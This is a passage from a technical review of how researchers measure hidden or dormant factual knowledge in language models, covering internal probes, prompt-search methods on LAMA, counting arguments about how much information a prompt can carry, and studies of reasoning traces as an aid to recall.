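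Tao and colleagues also found that letting a model say "unsure" can hide correct answers. They instructed the model to say "unsure" if it didn't know, and included an example in which "unsure" was the answer to a question about an invented country. In some cases the model replied "unsure" when the correct answer, or part of it, was the second most likely token.

To measure this effect, they removed "unsure", blanks and other uninformative tokens from the model's options and had it continue from the most likely remaining token. Accuracy rose by between 0 and about 12 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. The largest gain was for Llama 3 70B on common DBpedia entities, from 11.2% to 23.0%.

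Letting Llama 3 8B answer "unsure" suppressed some correct answers but many more wrong ones. More than half of its responses on DBpedia were uninformative, but removing the option raised its accuracy on common entities by only 3.8 points. Fewer than one in ten of the uninformative responses became correct.

### What the probe may have learned

*Inside-Out* trained its probe on 2,000 questions about the same four relations as the test, so the probe itself could contain the facts it seems to find in the model.

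Gekhman and colleagues removed every training question that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Otherwise the probe could have learned about a couple from a question about one spouse and been tested with a question about the other. Training on only 1,000 questions gave nearly the same results. These precautions make it very unlikely that the probe memorised the test facts.

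The probe could still have learned general patterns, for example that a large record label is more often correct than an obscure one. This is less of a problem for questions about marriages, where few answers recur, and the probe beat the external scores there too.

The probe may also have learned partly to recognize what a database entry looks like. Every correct answer in the training data matched the database's reference answer exactly, and the researchers added reference answers to the test as well, while the wrong answers were whatever the models had produced. A classifier given only the text of the answers could check this.

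Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran such a check on a different task, writing conclusions to logical arguments. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Short names leave much less room for such clues than whole sentences do, so this result is a reason to run the check on *Inside-Out* but does not refute it.

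A probe might also detect easy questions instead of correct answers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's internal states did about as well as probes on the model's own, largely because models tend to fail on the same questions. On factual questions, probes on the model's own states did about 5% better, but only where the two models' results differed.

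K avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe almost entirely on questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one from the same model. If they had taken correct answers from known questions and wrong answers from unknown ones, the probe could have learned to tell known questions from unknown ones.

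Even within one question, a high score may reflect a strong association rather than a true fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city it strongly associates with him. Methods for detecting errors from internal states did much worse on these mistakes than on mistakes without such an association. So a probe's top-ranked answer is better evidence of knowledge when the alternatives include tempting mistakes, like "BMW" for the B58. Gekhman and colleagues sampled the wrong answers from the model itself, which tends to produce mistakes of this kind.

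The best evidence that probes detect something the model learned comes from Ye and colleagues, because they could search OLMo 2's training text. Across three model sizes and four prompting methods, their linear probes scored 69 to 86% on material from the training data and 49 to 70% on later events. If the probes had only learned the task from their labels, they should have scored about the same on both. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the later questions came from news and current events and included only questions the models had failed.

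When asked about entities that appeared exactly once in the training text, the 7B model answered 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the probe scored 84%. The 32B model answered 68% correctly, and the probe again scored 84%. Model accuracy and probe scores aren't directly comparable, but the trend suggests that larger models express more of what a probe can read.

A single probe may not be able to read every kind of fact. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, although training on more than 40 datasets largely fixed this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes similar failures when a probe trained on positive statements is tested on negated ones. The results in *Inside-Out* cover four relations, and the probe was trained on all of them.

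### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues also argue more broadly that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities, and that a badly placed threshold conceals it.

Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model, answered "YES" every time it was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises, although only half of the 1,200 conclusions did. A probe of its internal states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time. Much of this information was also in the model's output scores, since the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked the valid conclusion higher 89% of the time. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but its lead was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without any access to the internal states.

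The probe's remaining advantage shrank with size. For Qwen3 8B, the probe ranked about 99% of pairs correctly and the model's own scores 98%.

This explanation doesn't directly apply to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. The probe also beat P(True), which is essentially the quantity that Villuri and colleagues recommend, since it rises with the difference between the model's scores for "A" and "B".

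Their criticism does show that the comparison was uneven, though, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers while P(True) used a fixed prompt and no training. By definition, knowledge is hidden only if the internal score beats every possible external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. A better prompt for judging answers might close part of the 40% gap.

*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports a gap that is harder to close. Probes stayed well ahead of the model's own scores, even when researchers read those scores at the most favourable position. The researchers also trained probes on randomised labels to see how much a probe could learn by itself. Together, these studies suggest that internal states contain some extra information, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the task and on how hard researchers try to read the outputs.

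### Would another prompt bring the answer out?

K measures recognition rather than recall, because the probe reads the model's internal state after the model has processed the proposed answer. People, too, often recognise a name they could not have produced.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* found a similar difference without using probes. Given a correct first token and an equally likely incorrect one, the models continued the correct one more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. But this signal was too weak for Llama 3.1 8B to find the answer by itself. When it had to search for the right beginning, it usually preferred a wrong one of its own.

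A better context might have been enough to bring out the missing facts in *Inside-Out*. The definition of K averages over different wordings of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used one wording because of the cost, and they did not try to optimise the prompt. So when an answer never appeared in 1,000 samples, it had been tested under only one prompt. Sampling again from the same prompt is a poor way to look for it, since a different prompt could make a very unlikely answer the most likely one. Calderon and colleagues found this kind of change when they supplied the opening of a Wikipedia article.

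Researchers could combine the two methods by taking the 7.2% of questions where the probe ranked an answer first but the model never produced it, and giving the model a passage that stops just before that answer. If the model then produced the answer, the fact would be dormant in the ordinary sense, and prompting could have revealed it without the probe. If the model didn't produce it there or under any other prompt, either the model holds information that it can use only to judge answers, or the probe is responding to something other than the fact.

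Outsiders can't run this test on most frontier models because they can't access the models' internal states. *Inside-Out* measured hidden factual knowledge directly in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which could answer only about a fifth of the questions.

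## Whether a prompt finds an answer or supplies it

A new prompt that turns a wrong answer into a right one may have helped the model recall a fact, or it may have supplied information about the answer. A prompt can supply such information without mentioning the answer, by steering the model towards answers that are usually right. To tell which happened, researchers ask how well the prompt, or the data used to create it, would do without anything the model has learned.

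### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) started this line of work in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* with a benchmark called LAMA. It turns facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counts a fact as known if the model's most probable word is the right one. Its largest part has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, a public database, covering 41 relations such as place of birth and native language. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation and used only single-token answers. BERT-base, a small Google model from 2018 that fills in masked words, got 31.1% right.

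"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" treats its scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. For some relations, other templates worked better than the one used, so a model that failed with one template might succeed with another. For example, when the larger version of BERT had to say where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, it gave Rome a probability almost equal to that of Florence, the correct answer, but ranked Rome first. A slightly different template might have put Florence ahead.

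The lower bound assumes that right answers come from learned facts, but some could be guesses. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0% on LAMA, compared with BERT's 31.1%, so BERT could have learned fewer facts than its score suggests, as well as more. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have picked up which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences that state the facts.

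### The search for better prompts

Other researchers tried to raise the bound by searching for better prompts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) compare three such searches in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. Each search tuned a prompt for every relation on Wikidata facts that do not appear in LAMA.

The first, LPAQA, collected alternative wordings by text mining and paraphrasing and kept the ones that worked best, which raised BERT-base's score to 34.1%. The second, AutoPrompt, builds a prompt by repeatedly swapping one token for another that makes the right answers more probable. AutoPrompt reached 42.2%, though its prompts are often nonsense. The one for a person's citizenship includes the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

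A network first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a few vectors that need not match any word. Researchers call these vectors a soft prompt. OptiPrompt brought the score to 48.6%.

Researchers at the time usually concluded that BERT had learned at least 48.6% of these facts, because facts about other people seemed useless for guessing the answers. For example, knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't help you guess where John Donne was born.

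### Correct answers from an untrained network

Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with two simple programs that contain no language model. One always gave the most common answer in the tuning data and got 17.3% of LAMA right. The other, a Naive Bayes classifier, also counted which words in a name go with which answers and got 24.6%. It learned, for example, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. It scored 62.0% on questions about manufacturers.

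So the tuning data contained enough patterns to answer many of the questions. To test whether prompts could exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues ran the same searches on a network with BERT's design but random weights. OptiPrompt still got some correct answers from it, mostly by making it give the most common answer for the relation. Because the network had learned nothing beforehand, those answers can only have come from the tuning data.

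AutoPrompt got no correct answers from the random network, but its prompts could still supply answers on a trained network, which has much more for a search to exploit. On the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time, and its prompt for the positions people held produced "bishop" for every person in the test. In another control, Zhong and colleagues randomised only the word vectors and kept the rest of the trained network, so that it could no longer connect a name with anything it had learned about that name. AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both still got some answers right.

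The classifier identifies facts that anyone could guess from the tuning data. The random network tests whether a search method can write information into a prompt, but a method that fails this test may still add information to prompts for a trained model.

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if it could be predicted by either the Naive Bayes classifier or a randomised BERT that had been trained on the tuning data. There were 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a separate column for the relation between countries and their capitals.

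| Prompt | All facts | Capitals | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1 | 68.0 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 65.0 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 58.0 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 59.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt's gain over the handwritten prompts is 11.1 points on all facts but only 2.4 points on the hard ones. Most of what it added was probably guesswork. The capitals point the same way, since the classifier could predict only 0.3% of them and the handwritten prompt did best. (Zhong and colleagues suggest a different reason, that few prompts work well for capitals and a search has trouble finding them.)

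OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on hard facts is better evidence that a prompt can bring out facts the model already has. Only OptiPrompt correctly answered that Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo; the handwritten prompt gave London and AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen. But Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still guess hard facts from patterns their classifiers missed. The split also discards easy facts that BERT had actually learned. So neither 48.6% nor 33.0% is a lower bound in the original sense.

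Later work found the same problem elsewhere. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a learned prefix on a randomly initialised GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did much better than chance, apparently by learning the most common label. Youssef and colleagues describe several remedies. One test set makes all answers equally common, and another leaves out names that reveal the answer. A third adjusts the model's probabilities so that every candidate is equally likely when the prompt contains no name. A fourth compares the right answer's probability under the right relation with its probability under a wrong one, which discounts associations between words that merely tend to appear together.

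### How much a prompt can carry

A counting argument shows when a prompt cannot possibly contain the answers. There are 50,000^20 different prompts of 20 tokens if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so choosing one of them conveys at most

20 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 312 bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Now take 1,000 facts that have nothing to do with each other, each with 100 equally likely candidates. Specifying them all takes

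1,000 × log₂(100) ≈ 6,644 bits.

A single 20-token prompt used for all 1,000 questions cannot contain all the answers. At about 6.6 bits per answer, it could encode about 47 of them.

Someone could do better than 47 by trying every possible prompt on the 1,000 questions and keeping the luckiest. Suppose the model knows none of the facts, so that each prompt produces a list of blind guesses. The expected number of prompts that get at least a share a of the answers right is at most

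50,000^20 × 2^(−1,000 D), with D = a log₂(a/0.01) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/0.99).

This falls below 1 when a is about 0.13. So even the best 20-token prompt would be unlikely to get much more than 13% right, and a score of 60% would have to come from what the model had learned. If the designer tunes the prompt on facts that aren't in the test, as the LAMA searches did, the limit is much lower. Unrelated facts carry no information about each other, so the prompt should score about 1% on the test, however long it is.

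Real facts are related to one another, and some answers are more likely than others. In LAMA, 60% of the native-language answers are "French". A prompt needs less than 16 bits of information to make the model say "French" every time, and the model then gets 600 of 1,000 such questions right. The counting argument can rule out that a prompt contains all the answers, but only controls like those of Zhong and colleagues can rule out that it helps the model guess.

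The argument also doesn't cover soft prompts. Each OptiPrompt vector has 768 numbers, so at 16 bits per number it can hold 12,288 bits, almost twice what the 1,000 facts require. Soft prompts produced the higher figure in the increase from 31.1% to 48.6%, so the limit on 20 words doesn't apply to that increase.

The limit also doesn't help when someone writes a new prompt for every question, as most users do, because a single token can carry more bits than it takes to pick one candidate out of 100. Each such prompt needs its own check for clues, like the filters that Calderon and colleagues applied to their Wikipedia passages.

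### What a prompt can do to a fixed network

Counting shows how much information a prompt can carry, but not whether a network can use it. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) addresses that question. It first constructs a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which one learned vector determines the response to every possible one-token input. The vector works as a lookup table from which the network reads the relevant entry, so the vector supplies every answer.

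Networks trained on ordinary text don't work like this, and a prompt has less control over them. Transformers use attention, in which each token draws information from the others according to weights that add up to 1. Let A_ij be the weight that token i gives to token j, and suppose a learned vector placed before the text takes a share α of token i's attention. The remaining weights shrink in proportion:

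A'_ij = (1 − α) A_ij

If two words had weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and the prefix takes half the attention, they end up with 0.3 and 0.15. The first still gets twice as much as the second. The output of the attention layer changes from t to

t' = α v + (1 − α) t,

where v depends on the prefix and not on the text. Within that layer, the prefix can push the output in a fixed direction but cannot change which words matter most relative to each other. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine attention. The same limit applies to prompts made of words, since a learned prefix can do anything they can.

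Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers. One had learned to sort numbers in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a learned prefix achieved 0% on the same task. Another had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) but was not told which one to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. Prefixes raised its accuracy on each task to between 90 and 98%. A prefix could also get it to combine two of these skills, sorting a list and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. On a new task, counting how often each number appeared, a prefix reached only 1% accuracy.

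Petrov and colleagues therefore suggest that a prefix can bring out or combine what a model has already learned but cannot teach it something completely new. The four-task result is close to what people mean by switching on dormant knowledge, although it concerns skills rather than facts.

The attention formula covers a single layer, but a shift in that layer's output can change attention in the next, as Petrov and colleagues point out. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in large models, especially when the prefix is long compared with the input. Some of this change could be the shrinking that the formula predicts, and some could come from shifted outputs affecting attention in later layers.

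A few months later the same three researchers seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* similarly proves that some finite transformer can carry out any computation given the right prompt. Petrov (2025) reconciles the two conclusions in the thesis *Universal In-context Approximation*. A prefix still cannot change attention over the text, but it doesn't need to, because attention is so good at approximating smooth functions.

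Universality proofs reveal little about which facts a model has stored. They show that a suitable transformer exists, and Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that many such results rely on specially constructed networks. The prompt in these proofs specifies the function, so if the function is a table of birthplaces, the prompt supplied the birthplaces.

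Yu and colleagues also prove limits for prompts made of words. There are fewer short prompts than long answers, so for any model there are long answers that no short prompt can reliably produce. A prompt far longer than the answer can outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions. They also show that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer, so no known method can solve every case efficiently. A search that fails to bring out a fact may therefore have missed a prompt that works.

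### Choosing among learned answers

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) offer another way to think about prompts in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor, meaning one that weighs up the situations it met in training and updates those weights as it reads the prompt. In a simplified form,

P(a | q, c) = Σ_s P(s | q, c) × P(a | q, s),

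where q is the question, c the rest of the prompt, a an answer and s a possible situation. A prompt changes the weights on the situations. It doesn't change what the model learned about each one, and Genewein and colleagues argue that some limits of prompting can only be overcome by changing the network's weights.

An instruction to answer as of a given year can bring out an answer without supplying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Lee held an office in 2015 and Kim held it in 2020, and that a model has learned both facts. When the year is clear, the model gives the right name with probability 0.9 and the other name with probability 0.05. Without a date, it puts a weight of 0.3 on 2015 and 0.7 on 2020, so it answers Kim with probability of about 0.65 and Lee with about 0.31. Adding "as of 2015" might raise the weight on 2015 to 0.95, which would raise Lee's probability to about 0.86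 even though the date doesn't name Lee.

The date changed the question, though, so Kim was not a wrong answer to the first version. A fair test asks about several years and checks whether each answer fits its year, because with only one past year, a model could pass by naming any earlier holder it knew. Youssef and colleagues list two test sets for facts that change, TEMPLAMA for time and SituatedQA for time and place.

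An expert persona, such as an instruction to answer as a historian, is usually the same for every question. The counting argument implies that it cannot contain many unrelated facts, so a large gain on such facts would have to come from the model. But a persona could also make a model guess more often. Tao and colleagues' experiments with the "unsure" option showed how much a score can depend on how often a model answers. A test should therefore count wrong answers as well as right ones, and compare the expert persona with an irrelevant one of similar length.

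The language of the question is harder to judge because it can itself be a clue. If someone asks in Norwegian where Francis Hagerup worked, Oslo becomes a better guess even for a model whose training data never mentioned him. The language could also help the model recall what it learned about him from Norwegian text. To separate the two effects, a researcher could ask in Norwegian about people who worked elsewhere. If the clue is responsible, the model should start answering Oslo for them too.

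### Adding related facts

Putting background information in the prompt often helps a model answer correctly. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) notes that relevant passages significantly raised BERT's scores on LAMA. Passages that don't state the answer are the more interesting case, because a passage that states the answer supplies it.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Prompting Large Language Models with Partial Knowledge for Answering Questions*. They started with two-step questions, such as which year the team owned by Tom Gores won the championship. They kept the questions that a model failed three times and looked up related facts in a database. They then removed every fact that contained the answer or that the model didn't label as true in all three attempts. The model apparently already had the remaining information, such as the fact that Gores owns the Detroit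 Pistons.

With that kind of fact in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered 33.3% of the failed questions from the ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) dataset, but only 5.9% of those from 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki). Yan and colleagues describe this as awakening the model's knowledge.

The comparison starts from zero only because it was limited to questions the model had failed. The model would have answered some of them correctly on another try. When a question counted as correct if any of ten answers was right, the model got 19.5% of the failed CWQ questions without extra facts and 45.1% with them. On 2Wiki, the score rose only from 16.2% to 17.6%.

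The Pistons fact also identifies the team, so the model no longer has to. This didn't matter much on CWQ, where stating only the type of entity, such as that Gores is a sports team owner, worked about as well (33.1%). Facts about other people or teams, using the same relation, gave only 12.5%. As one would expect of a cue to memory, the benefit on CWQ seems to depend on saying something about the right person or team, even if it doesn't bring the model closer to the answer.

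A second experiment avoids the selection problem because it includes questions that the models could already answer. One version adds only the general type of the person or thing in the question, such as "human" or "country". The model infers this type from the question. (Facts that a model generates for itself belong with reasoning.) This adds almost no outside information, so any improvement is unlikely to come from the prompt supplying the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the added type. Mintaka is a third set of questions.

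| Model | Mintaka | 2Wiki | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.3 → 53.9 | 32.8 → 42.7 | 37.9 → 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.9 → 56.4 | 32.7 → 40.4 | 43.6 → 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.1 → 63.0 | 39.5 → 48.8 | 51.0 → 48.2 |

2Wiki gains 8 to 10 points, while the other two sets change by about 3 points or less in either direction. Oddly, 2Wiki benefited most here and hardly at all in the first experiment. Perhaps the selection had removed the questions that the models get right some of the time, which are the easiest to turn into correct answers.

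Adding more related material to a prompt can lower a model's score. When Yan and colleagues combined three kinds of added information, Llama 3.1 8B's score on Mintaka fell from 51.3% to 37.0%. One of the three kinds attaches another entity's details to the entity in the question, so some of the added statements were probably false.

### When the question contains the answer

Leading questions and multiple-choice questions fall between finding an answer and supplying it, because the prompt contains the answer but the model still has to accept or choose it. The counting argument helps to measure how much each contributes. Suppose again that 100 cities are equally likely to be Conti's birthplace, so that naming the right one takes 6.6 bits. If the prompt asks "Was Conti born in Florence?", the model's yes or no supplies at most 1 bit. If the prompt lists four equally plausible cities, the model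 supplies 2 bits by choosing the right one, and the list supplies the other 4.6.

A "yes" to the leading question may be very weak evidence that the model knows the answer, since some models agree with almost anything. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B said "YES" to every conclusion it was shown. A leading question can also lead a model to a wrong answer. To test whether a "yes" reflects knowledge, a researcher can ask the same question about Rome, Naples and Milan, and give credit only if the model accepts Florence and rejects the others. The researcher should ask the follow-up, "Where was Conti born?", in a new conversation, because once "Florence" is in the context, a correct answer may just repeat it.

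In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options should vary, and the wrong options should be mistakes the model tends to make. It also helps to know how often a model can guess the right option. Ye and colleagues' models chose correctly on about 33 to 44% of questions on events they couldn't have known about, so 25% is too low a baseline for four options.

The same approach works for hints that only narrow down the possible answers. If a hint rules out 90 of the 100 cities, someone who knows nothing else will be right 10% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time over many such questions must be using information beyond the hints, even though each hint supplied half the information needed for the answer.

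## Reasoning before answering as a way to recall

Writing out a reasoning trace helps a model with mathematics because it can work through a problem one step at a time. Models also often do better when they reason before answering a question such as who wrote a given book, even though it has no steps to work through.

A trace adds context to the question, much as a longer prompt does, but the model writes it from its own weights. It therefore can't bring in information from outside. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a formal version of this. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model, and R its final answer after any amount of reasoning or repeated sampling. Then

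I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c),

where I(A; X | c) is the number of bits that X reveals about the correct answer. If a model's training contained nothing about a fact, and nobody could infer the fact from anything else, the right-hand side is zero and reasoning cannot help. With 100 equally likely answers, a bound that Zhao and colleagues derive from this puts the error rate at about 85% or more. (Blind guessing would actually be wrong 99% of the time.)

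If the question stays the same and only the reasoning changes, nobody has supplied the answer. The model may have recalled it, inferred it, or used other things it knows to narrow down a guess.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used 1,000 closed-book questions from each of two sets, SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. SimpleQA Verified is a corrected selection from a benchmark of difficult, human-written questions. EntityQuestions puts names into fixed templates, and the researchers kept the four relations used in *Inside-Out* (spouse, manufacturer, record label and author). Each model answered every question 100 times in each mode.

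Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets. The gain often grew with k, and pass@k nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified.

The results at high k indicate which answers reasoning helps with. If reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer on each try from 0.2 to 0.6, pass@1 triples, but pass@100 is nearly 1 either way. If it instead raises the chance from 0.0005 to 0.05, pass@100 goes from about 0.05 to 0.99. A gap that persists at 100 tries therefore means that, without reasoning, the model had almost no chance of answering some questions correctly on any given try.

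Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, found a different pattern when they trained models to answer factual questions directly, with no reasoning text. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The trained models often did as well in one or two tries as the same models had done in 16 or 32 tries before training, but the gap between them was much smaller when both had 256 tries. The training mostly made the models more likely to give correct answers that they already gave occasionally.

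Gekhman and colleagues describe the answers that reasoning adds as effectively unreachable without it, but this depends partly on how they sampled. They used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, so a correct answer that begins with a discarded token can never appear. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they kept the tokens that make up the top 95% of the probability, with reasoning on or off. For Qwen3-32B, they used the developer's recommended settings, which keep 95% with reasoning on but only 80% with it off. This difference probably widens the gap between Qwen's results with and without reasoning at high k.

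The gains don't seem to come from breaking complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified need only one step. The more complex ones did not benefit more from reasoning, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

### More text, more computation

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces a token. Each extra token adds another pass through the layers, and later tokens can use the results of earlier passes. Even meaningless text might therefore help a model find an answer.

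Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash by replacing each reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated to match the original's length, and having the model answer again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a single try. The last three rows leave out 25 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 39 from EntityQuestions because those questions had no traces of one of the kinds compared.

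| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Reasoning on | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Reasoning on, only traces that state facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning on, only traces whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

Meaningless text seems to account for most of the gain on a single try, but it falls short of real reasoning over many tries. One reason may be that real reasoning differs from one try to the next, so each try starts from a new context, while the meaningless text changes only in length.

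The model might also do better with dummy text because its developers trained it more in reasoning mode. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues kept reasoning mode on but included "Let me think." only once. Repeating the phrase worked better, so the length of the text matters as well as the mode. On SimpleQA Verified, though, results improved only up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

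One of the paper's examples is the question of what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the trace only restated the question and planned a web search the model couldn't carry out. The long dummy text also led to 2018, but the single sentence led to a wrong answer. The two years are so close that the correct answer could have been luck, but the example illustrates the effect that the averages measure.

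Other evidence on meaningless text is mixed. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put rows of dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. The researchers could read the retrieved fact from the model's internal states at the dots, and copying those states into a different question made the original question's answer more likely. But the extra computation may have helped more with the arithmetic in these questions than with recall. When the model had to add two facts and got the sum wrong, both facts were still readable at the dots and only the sum was missing. *Think Fast* (2026) found no overall benefit from counting sequences across its benchmarks, though repeating the question once helped some models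 a little.

Real reasoning also stops helping past a certain length. Zhao and colleagues varied how long 14 models reasoned about factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. For GPT-5 mini, increasing reasoning from about 300 to 3,300 tokens raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by over 15 percentage points.

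### Recalling one fact by way of others

In its traces on simple questions, the model tends to list possible answers, plan searches and mention related facts. It rarely makes deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts help the model recall the answer, an effect they call factual priming. They compare it to human memory, in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

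To test the idea, they had another model extract the facts from each reasoning trace and remove those that only repeated the question. That model then removed every statement linking the question to the correct answer or to the answer Gemini 2.5 Flash had given. They gave the remaining facts back to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either in place of its reasoning trace or in the prompt with reasoning turned off.

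Both versions did much better than meaningless text of the same length, so the gain wasn't just due to extra computation. The short list brought back most of the benefit of full reasoning, and on EntityQuestions it worked just as well when it replaced the full trace.

In one example, researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev as the tenth. The researchers then extracted the facts from its reasoning, removed the tenth king, and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning turned off. It again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

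The list of nine kings makes the question easier, because the model no longer has to count and only has to produce the next name. The list also rules out nine wrong answers. But the name Birendra doesn't follow from the other names, so it must have come from the weights. In effect, the model wrote its own version of the test that Calderon and colleagues use for encoded facts, in which a passage stops just before the answer. This suggests a way to bring out a dormant fact without already having the paragraph that contains it.

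The filter left in statements that mentioned the correct answer without linking it to the question. For example, a trace might mention the correct record label in connection with another band, and the model would then partly be choosing its answer from names already in the trace. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than the filler. So some of the benefit came from mentions of the answer, and some from the other facts.

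*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* shows more directly that context can control recall without carrying the answer. The 2026 study tested facts that a model had learned from plain statements but could not produce when the request took the form of a list. When researchers replaced one internal state, which reflected the form of the request, with the state that a plain statement produces, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse swap lowered accuracy on plain statements from 99.7% to 2.3%, and a random state of the same size did not restore recall. Much of the effect came from a single direction in the internal states, and a direction taken from another kind of fact worked almost as well. For capitals, it gave 91.0% accuracy, compared with 92.1% for one taken from capitals. Since the direction works across unrelated facts, it cannot contain their answers. Reasoning may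 sometimes help by moving the model into a similar state, though the experiment didn't involve reasoning traces.

### When the trace contains a false fact

The model generates the related facts itself, so some are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact separately, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. They left out traces that stated no facts or that they couldn't verify. They divided the rest into clean traces, whose facts were all correct, and traces with at least one false fact.

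On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of reasoning traces without a false fact led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with one. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this difference probably comes from the questions themselves, since a model that knows little about an obscure person will tend to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared clean and false traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They fitted a line to the success rate of the false traces against that of the clean ones, and its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line passes near the origin, false traces are right about 42% of the time on a question where clean traces are right 50% of the time.

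Even this may overstate the effect, because chance variation in rates based on so few traces also tends to pull the slope below 1. The last two rows of the table give another estimate, on the same questions. Keeping only the traces whose facts were all correct raised accuracy by 1.1 and 1.4 points over keeping every trace that stated facts. The difference between clean and false traces must be larger than that, since the traces that stated facts include the clean ones, but it appears to be far smaller than the raw gaps of 15 and 39 points.

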